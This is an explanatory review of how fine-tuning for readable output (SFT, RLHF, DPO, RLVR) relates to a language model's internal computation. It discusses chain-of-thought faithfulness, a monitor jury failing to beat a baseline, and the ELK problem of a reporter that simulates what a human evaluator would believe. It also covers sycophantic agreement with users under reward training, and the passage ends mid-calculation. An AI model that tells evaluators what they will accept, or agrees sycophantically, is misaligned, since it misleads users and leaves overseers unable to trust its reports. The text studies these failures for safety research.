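# Fine-tuning language models for human-readable output: what is optimised and what happens inside the model

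## How a text predictor becomes a readable assistant

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge collection of writing, including web pages, books and code. This stage is called pretraining. The resulting base model continues whatever a user types but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, or fine-tune it, to produce output that readers find clear, helpful and natural. This training is based on what the model writes, not the calculation that produces it, so readable output may reveal a good deal about that calculation or very little.

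### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first cuts the input into tokens, chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The cuts vary by model. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*.

Each token then becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list at one position draw on lists only from earlier positions. A small network then transforms the list at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the list instead of overwriting it, so information accumulates from layer to layer. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google,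 has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per position in each layer, so a ten-token prompt produces roughly 870,000 activations.

After the last layer, a final step converts the list of numbers at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software uses the probabilities at the last position to pick the next token, usually with some randomness, then appends it to the text and runs the model again for each further token.

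During pretraining, the model outputs probabilities for the next token at each position in the training text. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The parameters are the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine what each layer does. They change only during training, whereas the model computes new activations for every input. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), pretraining commonly uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more.

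### One prompt, layer by layer

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, followed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it. The prompt does not contain the word "Texas". To see whether the network supplies it, they used a lens, a method that turns the activations at a middle layer into a ranking of words. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final step early. The Jacobian lens, which they prefer for reading, first accounts for what later layers usually do with such activations.

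With the Jacobian lens, *Texas* is among the top five words at the position of "Dallas" from layer 6 onwards, but *Dallas* stays first there until layer 28. At the last position, "is", *Texas* enters the top five at layer 23 and ranks first at layer 25. *Austin* enters the top five one layer later. *Dallas* then ranks first for five layers, until *Austin* replaces it at layer 31. The final step gives *Austin* a probability of 92%.

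Attention carries information between positions. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) observed this in GPT-2, a much older model, on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of *Tokyo*, measured by the logit lens, rose from below 1% before one attention step to 25% after it. The two largest contributions to that step could be read as Japanese concepts and as "cities".

Such readings are only suggestive. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first in a middle layer, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top word. Zahedi and colleagues therefore also edited the activations. At layer 21, at the position of "Dallas", they replaced the component for *Texas* with one for *California* and let the remaining layers run. The output became *Sacramento*, at 89%. Across 40 such swaps between American states, the edit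 produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same swap at the last position, where *Texas* is just as readable, produced the new capital at most 8% of the time, and on the Dallas prompt the model named California instead. So the model worked out the capital from only one of the two places where the state was readable. The result comes from one small model, on prompts it answered correctly (25 of 46 for American cities), but research on the inside of language models has repeatedly found that a model can contain information it doesn't use.

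### From completing text to answering

The RLHF Book, an online textbook on fine-tuning, compares a base model with an assistant by giving both the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, mentions the governor of Florida and John McCain in the same sentence, and then moves on to an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the remark that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that base model, replies that Bush was president in 2006, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

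Both outputs begin with the name. The base model's rambling is a plausible prediction of web text, since many web pages run on like that. The later training visibly changed the form of the output, so that the model treats the words as a question, responds in a full sentence, adds one relevant detail and stops. The contrast would be somewhat weaker with a newer base model because, as Lambert notes, developers now use better mixtures of training text and an intermediate stage (midtraining) that make base models more flexible.

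Post-training turns the base model into the finished assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. The model is scored as in pretraining, by how probable it makes each successive token of the example answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant model from 2022, used roughly 13,000 examples written by people, according to Barolo, while current developers often use millions and include machine-written ones. SFT teaches the model to imitate good answers, but the examples don't show which of two passable answers is better or which answers to avoid.

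Preference training supplies that information through comparisons between answers. Lambert's example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, with two candidate answers. One describes how the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing, and the other tells of a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. A rater would presumably prefer the second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the answer. The language model then writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and a learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The objective also includes a KL penalty,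 which increases as the model's distribution over texts moves away from its starting distribution.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Lambert points out that much of the feedback now comes from other AI systems rather than people.

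The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers problems, and a program scores each answer by checking, for example, whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. During this stage the model typically learns to write a long chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its answer. Checking only the answer puts no constraint on how that reasoning is worded, but developers may add one. Barolo mentions a requirement that the reasoning stay in a consistent language so that people can read it.

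Actual recipes repeat and interleave these stages, but every stage scores the model's output rather than its activations. SFT compares predicted tokens with target tokens, a reward model scores an answer to a prompt, DPO uses pairs of answers, and a checking program checks a result.

### Four properties that come apart

People who call a model's output "readable" or "transparent" may mean any of four properties, and a text can have one without the others.

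Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check a text. Studies measure it in different ways. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade it from 0 to 4. The grade does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a confused chain of thought that explores wrong paths can get a 4 if a person can follow it. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. A complete derivation written in Chinese in response to an English question would get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

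Human-likeness is how closely a text resembles what people write, and it is distinct from readability. A proof that 97 is prime could divide 97 by every whole number from 2 to 96 and report each remainder in an identically worded sentence. A schoolchild could check it, but no mathematician would write it, because testing 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough. A mathematician's private shorthand is human writing that is close to unreadable for anyone else. Training that favours what readers like may affect both human-likeness and readability at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

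Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a reasoning step faithful when its content reflects the computation that produces the output. The model's activations must encode that content, and that encoding must help cause the output. Nobody can establish this from the text alone. Suppose a model answers "Paris" because it has memorised "Lyon, Paris" as a single association, but when asked to explain, it says that Lyon is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. The explanation is legible, human-like and true, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

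It can be hard to tell whether a real model takes such a shortcut, even with access to its activations. Zahedi and colleagues also tested cities outside the United States. In 77% of those cases, the capital became readable at the last position no later than the country did, which looks like a memorised shortcut. But when they swapped the country at the city's position, the answer changed to the new country's capital 98% of the time, which suggests that the model does use the country. The swap is stronger evidence because it tests an effect on the answer, though it doesn't rule out that both routes exist.

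The same difficulty arises with written reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to think step by step. For about nine in ten of the simple factual questions that the model got right, the correct answer was already the top-ranked word somewhere in the prompt, before any reasoning. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the figure was 5 to 7%, no better than for a wrong answer, so the model apparently reached those answers while writing. Because they made no edits in this experiment, it doesn't show whether the early answers caused the final ones, and the written steps may still have mattered.

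Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, so it depends on the observer as well as the text. The Chinese derivation is of little use to a monitor who reads only English but may be fine for one who reads both languages. Li and colleagues ask that a monitor beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before, and they report a case where the monitor failed to do so. DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, had analysed pieces of code for security flaws. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that identifying the flaw in the reasoning affects the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, using the code, the reasoning and a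 reference answer. The jury agreed with the human grade 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have agreed 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim about a buffer overflow that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

Li and colleagues found the reverse combination in factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that had not, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. But the monitor's success is weak evidence about the reasoning text, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

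### A score on text, a change in computation

Two models can write the same explanation of why Paris is the answer for Lyon, even if one worked through France and the other memorised the pair. Any score based only on the text will be the same for both. Training still changes the computation, because developers can change what a model writes only by changing the parameters that produce it. The central question is what happens to that computation when training rewards the text. It might stay much as it was in the base model, with a change only in the readout, the step that turns what the model represents into its answer. It might come to resemble the explanations that people reward. Or the text might improve for readers while the computation becomes less like what the text describes.

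Researchers study this in several ways. They analyse the training objective formally to establish which differences between outputs can affect the score in principle, and they examine the choices of raters and reward models to see which outputs score higher in practice. In controlled training experiments, they vary the reward and compare the resulting models. Studies of released reasoning models cover systems closer to those in use, but researchers cannot control how developers trained them. Other researchers compare the weights and features of models before and after post-training, where features are directions in the activations that respond to an identifiable property of the text. To test whether a model's answer differs from what it represents internally, they train simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations, or swap internal states between runs or models. Others compare the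 reasons a model gives for its answers with the measured causes, or use human data to examine whether output that resembles human writing comes from processing that resembles a human reader's.

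## What the training objective rewards and what it leaves open

To train a language model on raters' choices, developers first have to turn those choices into a number that an algorithm can maximise.

### From choices to rewards

Most work on RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things from the results of pairwise contests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the version for language models. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a reward r, a single number, and that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

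exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where exp(r) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With a gap of 0, the rater picks each answer half the time. With a gap of 2, the rater picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and with a gap of 4, 98%.

Nobody observes these rewards, so developers train the reward model to estimate them. The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to that choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss, which moves the score gaps towards values that predict the frequencies in the data. When raters split evenly between two answers, the loss is lowest with a gap of zero.

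A reward score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Rewards of 2, 2 and 0 for three answers predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 102, 102 and 100.

The standard formula also assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the answers. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people's preferences also depend on how capable they believe the system to be, and that simple priming can shift them. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects flawless driving will prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff. A reward model fitted to such choices reflects the rater's beliefs about the car as well as the rater's goals. Any other consistent habit of raters, such as preferring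 long answers, would affect the reward in the same way.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

In the reinforcement learning stage, the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to increase

average reward − β × KL(model, start)

Here "start" is the distribution over texts before this stage, usually that of the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its starting probability. The average is taken over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model writes things it would rarely have written before. The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

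Without the penalty, a model does best by writing only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of it in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where output became repetitive and less fluent. If several texts tie for the highest score, the model does equally well however it divides its output among them, even if it never writes some of them.

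With the penalty, there is exactly one best distribution:

target(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each text's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Z is the sum of these products over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes for any positive β, takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

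r(y) = β × log(target(y)/start(y)) + β × log Z

When we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the terms with the starting distribution cancel, leaving β × log Z − β × KL(model, target). Training can't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the model's distribution equals the target.

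### Three answers to one question

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question. One is clear and right, one is clear and wrong, and one is right but unreadable. The rater wants the truth but can't check it, so both clear answers get a reward of 2 and the unreadable one gets 0.

With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of each clear answer by exp(2), about 7.39, and that of the unreadable one by exp(0), which is 1. The products are 1.48, 2.22 and 0.50, and dividing each by their sum, 4.19, gives the new probabilities. With β = 0.5, the factor for the clear answers is exp(4), about 54.6.

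| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear and right | 0.20 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Clear and wrong | 0.30 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Unreadable and right | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Training raises the share of clear answers, which the rater preferred, from 50% to 88%, or to 98% with the weaker penalty. The share of correct answers falls from 70% to 47%, or to 41% with the weaker penalty, even though no rater preferred a false answer to a true one. It falls because the model started with three clear falsehoods for every two clear truths. The formula multiplies both by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same for every value of β.

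The result changes considerably if raters have even a small ability to tell the clear and right answer from the clear and wrong one. If they pick the right one 62% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.5. If the reward for the right answer rises to 2.5 and β = 0.5, the tuned model gives the right answer 64% of the time and the wrong one 35%. But if the wrong answer sounds more confident and raters favour it by the same margin, the model gives the wrong answer 80% of the time. A weaker penalty amplifies any slight preference the raters have, whether for the right answer or the wrong one.

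When the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, as in RLVR, training doesn't change the ratio between the clear right answer and the unreadable right one. If both right answers get a reward of 2 and the wrong one gets 0, with β = 1, the probabilities become 0.27 for clear and right, 0.05 for clear and wrong, and 0.68 for unreadable and right. The model is now right 95% of the time, but the ratio is still 2:5.

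### Bayesian updating and DPO

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The starting distribution is the prior (the probabilities before the evidence), and the reward supplies the evidence. In the example with β = 1, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the final probabilities unchanged. The rewards become 0, 0 and −2, and exp turns them into 1, 1 and 0.135. If we treat these as the probabilities that each answer is acceptable, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer, given that the answer was acceptable, as 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12 again.

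The evidence here concerns approval and gives no information about which of the two clear answers is true, so the updated distribution contains no more information about that fact than the starting one did.

The Bayesian reading also suggests a second way to reach the same distribution. The starting model writes answers, and a filter keeps every clear one and discards about 86% of the unreadable ones at random. Korbak and colleagues discuss filters of this kind as alternatives to fine-tuning. The filtered system would produce exactly the same distribution of answers as an ideally fine-tuned model. So the optimum determines the distribution of answers, but reaching it doesn't require changing the network's parameters.

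The formula is best taken as a description of where training is heading, because real training only approximates the optimum. The network may be unable to represent the target distribution, and developers stop training at some point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain the observation that reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

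DPO comes from the same formula. The rearranged version used in the proof expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, plus a term containing Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible text, which is impractical. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the probability ratios directly into the preference formula and train the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

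In the three-answer example with β = 1, training multiplied the probability of the clear and right answer by 1.76 and that of the unreadable one by 0.24. The logarithm of 1.76/0.24 is 2, which is the reward gap between them. The two clear answers have equal factors, so the implied gap between them is zero and the implied preference is 50%. If raters are equally likely to choose either one, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF and also leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

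### The underdetermination argument

All this concerns which texts a model writes. The argument that the reward leaves the internal computation open needs two premises.

The first premise is that the score depends only on text, as it does at every stage of the usual recipes. This includes the KL penalty, which depends only on the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to texts. A developer could make the premise false by rewarding something measured inside the network.

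The second premise is that different computations can produce the same texts with the same probabilities. For example, one model may link Lyon to Paris by identifying the country as France and then recalling its capital, while another has memorised the pair. Similarly, the filter that discards unreadable answers matches a fine-tuned network's output by entirely different means.

Two networks with the same output probabilities on the training prompts get the same value of the objective, even if their internal computations differ.

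This conclusion does not imply that the computation stays the same, or that it drifts away from the explanations the model writes. The reward still excludes computations that cannot produce the rewarded text. For example, a network that had only memorised the answers to some multiplications would fail on new ones, and a checking program would give it a lower score. More varied prompts exclude more computations, but no set of prompts can distinguish computations that give the same output on all of them.

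The objective is only one of the things that shape a model. Training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so in practice it can't reach many computations that would score well.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show how strongly a model's starting point can influence what it learns. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quote about a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba that initially produced the quote about 3.5% of the time, learned to produce it after about 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5%, never learned it, and neither did models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the quote. A model that never writes the target text never receives the reward, so training cannot reinforce that text.

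According to what the RLHF Book calls the elicitation theory, post-training mostly amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has. How far training can go beyond that behaviour depends on the kind of reward. Clay and colleagues report that partial credit for coming closer to the target can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed before. Their experiments make it plausible that training reuses existing computations, but don't show which ones, because they measure only which texts a model learns to write.

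The KL penalty only loosely constrains what happens inside the model, because two networks with identical output distributions receive the same penalty even if training has thoroughly reorganised one of them internally.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reaches some solutions more easily than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which neural networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training. If two computations both fit the rewarded text, training will probably find the simpler one first.

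The reward alone doesn't determine which computation a model learns, but training as a whole selects one non-randomly. Whether that computation resembles the model's explanations depends on what the base model contains and on what is simple for a network. Neither can be determined from the formula for the training objective, and researchers have to measure how close trained models stay to their base models.

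### A translator and a simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, poses a research problem in which the choice of computation matters a great deal. In its hypothetical setup, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever happens off screen. The model's internal state may carry information about the tampering that the predicted footage doesn't reveal. The problem is to train the system to report such information.

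The natural approach is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions given the predictor's internal state. People label the cases they can judge, and training rewards answers that match their labels. Two quite different reporters could match those labels well.

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines the direct translator and the human simulator by picturing the predictor and the person as each having a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how each affects the probabilities of others. The direct translator maps what the predictor represents about the world into the person's terms. The human simulator translates only the observations, then answers with what a person would conclude from them.

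Suppose the cameras are pointed at a diamond, and a thief fixes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and then steals it. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no, but the human simulator answers yes because a person watching the footage would think so.

When the footage isn't misleading, the human simulator and the translator give the same answers, so a reward for correct answers can't distinguish them. If the footage fooled the labellers in ten of 1,000 cases, the simulator could match all 1,000 labels while the translator would match 990, so the labelling errors would favour the simulator. If the developers found and removed those ten cases, both reporters would match all the remaining labels, and the reward would still give no reason to prefer the translator.

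A rater who judges a chat model's answers on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the labellers, although an ordinary chat model has no cameras and no separate reporter. The model can get approval by giving either the answer its internal state supports or the answer the rater will find believable. The two differ only where the rater is wrong or can't tell which answer is right, which is also where the reward gap in the three-answer example was zero.

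Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it reports what is most probable according to the system's own model of the world, and a system robustly capable if it gives the highest-scoring answer under every change of circumstances. Their first result on feedback is that if evaluators make mistakes in training that a system could learn to predict, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluation and none answers honestly.

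The second result covers feedback without mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels each piece of training code as correct or faulty and makes no errors, but would miss subtler bugs in other code. A system that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's verdict then do equally well in training. The theorem states that if the training method does not favour some robustly capable systems over others, it may produce the one that predicts the verdict.

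Both results depend on strong conditions. The first requires the system to fit the feedback perfectly, mistakes included, which real networks don't do. The second depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes an AI in this position as deciding for inscrutable reasons or by flipping a coin, but gradient descent is neither indifferent nor equivalent to a fair coin flip. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong.

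### Replies to the problem

The most hopeful reply is that honesty may be the simpler solution. The predictor already represents the fact that the diamond is missing, so a translator only has to report it, whereas a simulator also has to work out what a person would think.

Harris and colleagues cite some evidence that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels can avoid some of the weaker model's mistakes. It does better still if it is first trained on unlabelled data related to the task. This is also evidence that real training doesn't always end in the perfect imitation that the first theorem assumes. But the stronger model copies other mistakes, and Harris and colleagues argue that systematic errors are the most likely to survive. Agreeing with the user is also a simple rule, and it can earn a lot of reward.

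Translation may also not be simple. A large predictor's concepts may not match human ones, and Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* identifies mapping between the two models of the world as the core difficulty. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* objects that a strong demand for simplicity could exclude the direct translator, since it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. Simulating a person may be easy for a language model, because pretraining on human writing already trains it to predict what people would say. Friedl and colleagues leave this mismatch in concepts out of their theorems by assuming that the system and its developers share the same set of variables.

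Another approach is to find a structural difference between the two reporters that training could penalise. Alignment Research Center ran a contest for such ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Some proposals would detect a human simulator by testing whether the reporter helps to predict people in other tasks. The center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a simulator whose model of a person is too scrambled to help. Another idea is to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a simulator needs little from the predictor it is attached to. The counterexample is a reporter that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor.

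These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could pass, but no one has shown that ordinary training would produce anything so contrived. The centre deliberately rejects a proposal over a single possible failure, because it wants methods that work in the worst case. Someone who wants to know what current post-training does to current models can reasonably ask for more than proof that a failure is possible.

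Harris and colleagues instead gave the model a label describing its evaluator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another of Alibaba's open models, to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was in that case. If these values were evenly spread, rejecting and accepting wrong answers had the same average reward. Models trained without any label finished with a false-positive rate of 47.9%, compared with 47.4% before training. This is about what one would expect from the formula, since equal average rewards leave the model's starting tendency in place.

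Other models saw a label with the evaluator's suggestibility in every prompt. The researchers then tested them with a label of 0%, lower than any in training, and the false-positive rate fell to an average of 21.6%. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label, and three remained sycophantic. This result is encouraging for a small experiment, but the problem was easier than that of the stolen diamond. The reward favoured the true answer whenever the suggestibility was below 1, so the model could learn from the labels where truth and agreement differed. No available evaluator can provide that contrast in the diamond case.

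In experiments, today's best models seem to state the beliefs they otherwise act on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from a large number of its responses, then tested how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability recovered. It recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. This is evidence against a crude gap between what strong models state and how they behave. But the inferred belief also comes from outputs, and a model that simulated the same person in every response would be just as consistent.

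Researchers need evidence from inside the network to distinguish the two, and the usefulness of that evidence depends on how the network stores knowledge that doesn't appear in its output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes two possibilities for models that answer as a truthful persona in some contexts and an untruthful one in others. The truthful persona's knowledge might be readable from the activations in every context, so a probe could recover it even when the model gives a false answer. Or each persona's knowledge might be present only when that persona is, so a probe would find the truth only when the model was already giving it.

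## What raters and reward models favour in practice

Raters reward qualities other than truth, and these partly determine how far a model's answers drift from what the model represents internally. Researchers study these preferences by analysing recorded comparisons, which show directly which answers people or model judges pick, and by measuring the text that finished models write. The second method gives less direct evidence because pretraining and the example answers in SFT also shape that text.

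### Length and formatting

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints answers from two versions of Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?". After SFT, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, it gave similar information in nearly twice as many words, with five numbered points under bold labels, then a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. The answer grew even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length.

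Lambert says that average users often prefer long, complete answers to terse ones, and that length can make an answer seem thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. Some of this preference is reasonable. Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Starling Beta, an open chat model from 2024, rose ten places on it after training that also lengthened its answers, and Lambert thinks the extra length actually helped the voters.

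It is also hard to tell whether a preference for formatting reflects a real advantage or a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) asked two people and five language models to choose between answers in the same 30 pairs. One answer in each pair used Markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The people chose the Markdown answer 57% of the time. Four of the models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, while GPT-4o chose it about as often. With only two annotators, one of them the paper's first author, the human figure could easily be off by 13 points, so the smaller gaps are doubtful. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss, and they matter because models now provide much of the feedback used in training.

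Post-training may itself give model judges such biases. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had the base, SFT and DPO versions of two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge pairs of short stories. Training made the judges more sensitive to the length of a story and to the order in which the two stories appeared. A developer can cancel the effect of order by showing each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove a length bias, which then affects the reward.

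The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked which of two texts was better, every judge reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. When they asked which was more creative, both base models still reliably preferred the story, but the trained judges did not. Zephyr's SFT version picked the scrambled words 87% of the time.

### Familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters also favour typical text, meaning text of a familiar and predictable kind. They call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people like what they have met before and trust what they can process easily. As a measure of typicality they use the probability that a base model gives to a text, since pretraining teaches the model to predict a very large sample of writing. They then split the reward into two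 parts:

r(y) = usefulness(y) + α × log base(y)

Here base(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, and α is the weight raters give to typicality.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the base model's average log-probability per token predicted which answer people found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

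Matching on correctness removes the most obvious alternative explanation but leaves others. Well-organised prose may be both easier to predict and easier to use, in which case part of α reflects a real benefit to the reader. Length, which the regression did not include, may also contribute. Later tokens in a text are often easier to predict than the first ones, so a preference for long answers could show up as a preference for typical ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini found an extreme example of this length effect when the one-word story "Silence" initially scored as extremely unpredictable only because it was short.

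A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* used more data but was less controlled. Across four datasets, five base models without preference training gave the annotators' preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62% of cases. Some of the annotations came from GPT-4 rather than people. This agreement suggests that preference training partly strengthens tendencies from pretraining, though in this test the preferred answers may simply have been more correct.

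Post-training made both model families in the story experiment write more predictable stories. When asked which of two stories was better, however, no trained judge was as much as one percentage point more likely than its base model to pick the more predictable one. The experiment used only ten writing prompts and could have missed an increase of up to about 5 points on the most dissimilar pairs. At least for small models judging fiction, an increased preference for predictable text seems to be a lesser problem than length.

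### Confident tone and agreement

A rater who cannot check a claim has to go by how it reads. If people judge statements that are easier to process as truer, they may prefer a flat assertion to a hedged one without noticing that the hedge was justified. Evidence from finished models fits this idea only loosely. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that ChatGPT-4 used fewer markers of epistemic stance, the phrases writers use to show how sure they are. But the paper's own counts show that GPT-4o used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while every version of Llama 3, including the base versions, used them less. Base versions have had no preference training, so that training alone cannot explain the Llama pattern.

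It is easier to see why training would reward agreement with the user. A rater with a false belief tends to mark down an answer that contradicts it, unless the answer changes the rater's mind. Politeness also favours agreement, even when nobody is mistaken, because an honest verdict on someone's work can be unwelcome.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how language models balance being informative with being kind. In one scenario, a friend has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is told that the expert would give the cake one star out of five, and then chooses what the expert would say from eight options such as "terrible" or "not amazing". People who try to be both kind and informative often choose an indirect phrase like "not amazing". The researchers fitted a formula from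 cognitive science to the model's choices. In this formula, a speaker weighs how much a remark conveys, how good it makes the listener feel, and what it reveals about the speaker's own priorities.

They then tracked the three weights while training versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on two preference datasets, with either DPO or an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Across the eight combinations, the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, so a model's behaviour may not simply reflect its latest raters' preferences. But both starting models had already been post-trained by their developers, so earlier feedback may account for some of that difference. The scenarios also test tact more than agreement with false claims. Researchers would need controlled experiments to test whether training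 for approval makes wrong answers more convincing to evaluators, and access to a model's activations to tell whether it still represents the right answer when it agrees with a user.

### How a slight bias becomes a strong tendency

Training can amplify a mild preference among raters. Suppose a model writes in a familiar style half the time and an unfamiliar style the other half, and raters prefer the familiar one in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum of the penalised objective, training multiplies the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar outputs by exp(0.41/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β).

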